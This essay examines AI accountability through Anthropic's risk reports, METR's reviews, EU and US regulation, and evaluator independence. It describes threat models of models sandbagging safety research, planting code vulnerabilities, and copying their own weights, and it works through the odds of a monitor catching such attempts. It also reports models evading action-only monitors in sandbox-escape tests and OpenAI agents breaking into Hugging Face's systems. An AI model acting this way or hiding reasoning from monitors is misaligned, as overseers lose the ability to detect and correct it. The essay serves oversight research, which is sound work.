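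In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Deborah Raji and colleagues described how a company could audit a system before launching it. Drawing on practices in aerospace and medical devices, they divided the audit into five stages. Auditors first decide what the system is for and whom it might harm, then find out who is building it and how. They collect the design documents and model cards, test the system for the risks they have identified, and finally decide with the developers whether to go ahead and what to fix first. Internal auditors have access to training data and early versions that outsiders rarely see, and can object while the system is still easy to change. But they work for the company and, as the paper acknowledges, may share its blind spots.

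Developers of language models now publish system cards, often hundreds of pages long, with their main releases. These cards contain many test results, but the developer doesn't have to state what claim the results support. In a safety case, the developer must state that claim, so a reader can check whether it follows from the evidence.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues made an early attempt at such an argument for a commercial language model in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had given METR unredacted drafts and other private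 material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The fullest version so far is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's models as of July 15, 2026. One part covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide permissions inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could put too little effort into safety research, hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, or copy its own weights to an outside computer.

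The argument has eight main claims. Some concern how likely misalignment is and how much harm it would do, with separate claims for faults Anthropic knows about, unknown faults that affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown faults that appear only in particular circumstances. Others concern whether Anthropic would catch the problem in time. The last two are that the list of eight pathways is good enough and that nobody is likely to have planted a fault.

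Most of this depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. If the models lack that ability, finding no serious misalignment in tests and logs is good evidence that there is none. If they have it, Anthropic would see a clean record whether or not they were seriously misaligned, and several of the other claims would lose their support at once. The first claim is equivalent to the hospital's third, except that Anthropic offers evidence for it and discusses at length how it could be wrong.

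Anthropic lists four main limitations. Covert capabilities might be stronger than it thinks, models might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and faults that appear only in certain circumstances might be more harmful or harder to find. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which may catch errors in reasoning but can't add much confidence about whether Claude models hide things.

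### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

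Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

METR had reached similar verdicts on Anthropic's earlier reports. In March, METR (2026) mainly objected that models' awareness of being tested may weaken the evidence that they are well aligned. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report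 alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

In each case, METR was saying that the models were probably safe for now but that the developer hadn't shown it. A regulator licensing an oil platform would normally send such a safety case back, but METR could only publish its opinion.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try even if it could. METR mostly accepted the first argument, which holds only until models become capable enough. Developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so someone has to make the argument again each time, whereas a boiler doesn't become more powerful after its inspection. Once the argument fails, the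 developer needs one of the others, which METR found weak.

### What happens when monitoring gets harder

The argument from safeguards relies heavily on monitoring, in which people or other models review what a model writes and does. Anthropic claims that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many of them would be monitored, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and respond.

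Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, 80% of them where a monitor can see, and the monitor recognises 20% of those. Each attempt then has a 16% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. So a fairly poor monitor can support a strong claim. But if it recognises only 2% of the attempts it sees, the chance of catching any falls to 28%. (Both figures are too high if a model that has found one way past the monitor uses it again.)

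*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to consider how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might get harder. In December the UK AI Security Institute, which had published that study, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was happening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (the working they write out before an answer), and they can better control what that reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments) also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

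These experiments measured what models can do when asked, not whether they would hide their reasoning unprompted. But Anthropic's first claim is about ability, so the experiments are direct evidence against relying on that claim for later models. Developers may find the problem hard to avoid, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pre-training. Developers can also make it worse. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed that some training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to write whatever reasoning scores well.

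As models become more capable, the argument from inability and the argument from safeguards both weaken. In most engineering, a stronger part makes a safety case easier to write, but an AI developer has to find new evidence to support the same conclusion about the next model. That evidence might come from examining the model's internal activity, but auditing games have so far given only rough estimates of how often such methods detect faults, and only for faults that people planted.

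### Who can demand an answer

Anthropic chose to write its reports and to have METR review them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because those companies agreed to take part. Any company could have declined without penalty.

The European Union has gone furthest in holding developers accountable. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that accompanies the law calls for developers of the most capable models to report each model's risks to the Commission and explain why they consider those risks acceptable, which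 is close to making a safety case. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. In Bovens's terms, the Commission is a forum with real sanctions, though it has not yet fined anyone for a poor safety argument.

American developers mostly set their own conditions. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for how much its models speed up AI research, intended as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had judged that they hadn't, and nobody outside the company could overrule it. The critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's current safety policy has dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance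 about risk. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Mowshowitz thought the bill had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have replaced.

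The dispute over blocking is about who has the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer must show that an airliner's design meets the rules before selling it. The draft bill would have required the government to show that a model was dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the company, and METR's reviews suggest how hard that would be. METR couldn't show that Anthropic's models were dangerous, and Anthropic couldn't convince METR that they were safe, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is this inconclusive.

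Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge is that big companies would write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. That is a reason to look closely at who drafts the rules, but it doesn't refute the argument for having them, since the makers of aircraft and boilers also helped write the rules for their own products.

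### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic started one part of this plan on its own. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like an employee's. It also said evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), published on a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

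*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already dismissed the idea in September. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Open Philanthropy funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the company's 2025 pilot report. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

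The personal ties look less decisive after METR's autumn reviews, in which it publicly called its friends' report inadequate. The objection about power is harder to answer, because METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their review, a power that a bank doesn't have over its supervisor.

The first assessment under closer access also showed that readers may have to take much of an outsider's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

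In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues that it is too early to talk of auditors "verifying" safety cases, because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to act more like scientists by finding new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other companies could then try the same methods, and researchers with no stake in the industry could join the debate. Outsiders could also judge whether an evaluator does good work or is just friendly to the companies.

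That last point bears on whether evaluators should need a licence, which Anthropic's draft bill did not require. Without one, a company can choose a lenient evaluator, and an evaluator who misses an obvious fault can find another client. But a licensing board would have to test candidates on their methods, and if Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, a licence might mainly certify that its holder knows the current, weak ones. For now, it would be easier to require evaluators to disclose their ties and their evidence, and to stop developers from dismissing them for an unwelcome result.

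### Licences, codes and accident boards

In July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. A late change to the hanging rods had roughly doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, and nobody had recalculated whether they could bear it. Missouri later took away the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. It could do this because the law required a licensed engineer to approve the drawings, and because any competent engineer could have done the missing calculation. An AI company could also name a person to sign each safety case, but if the system failed, it would be much harder to identify a calculation that person should have done.

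Not all engineering relies on personal licences. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so regulators certify an aeroplane, for example, instead of licensing each of its designers. Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. The American body that sets engineering licence examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in its first five sessions.

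Engineering codes set out accepted practice in detail, and courts and inspectors use them to decide what a careful engineer would have done. They usually take years of accidents and experiments to write. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that politics moves much too slowly for AI, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the largest AI companies. An engineering code that took ten years to agree on would describe systems nobody used any more. A safety case can change faster, because the developer writes a new argument for each model, but someone competent still has to judge it.

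Older institutions also fail when they depend too much on the companies they oversee. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had not passed on important safety information to the agency. Anyone who wants to put evaluators inside AI companies should consider who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whom they must tell when they find a problem.

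The clearest gap is in investigating accidents. The NTSB can order companies to hand over evidence, and it is independent of both the industry and the regulator. American law keeps its conclusions about probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, so that people can help it find out what happened while a court decides separately who should pay. AI has no investigator with those powers. METR investigated one of the 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra says METR's report gives careful readers nearly as good a basis for interpreting the evidence as she has, but METR has no legal power to make a company hand over its logs.
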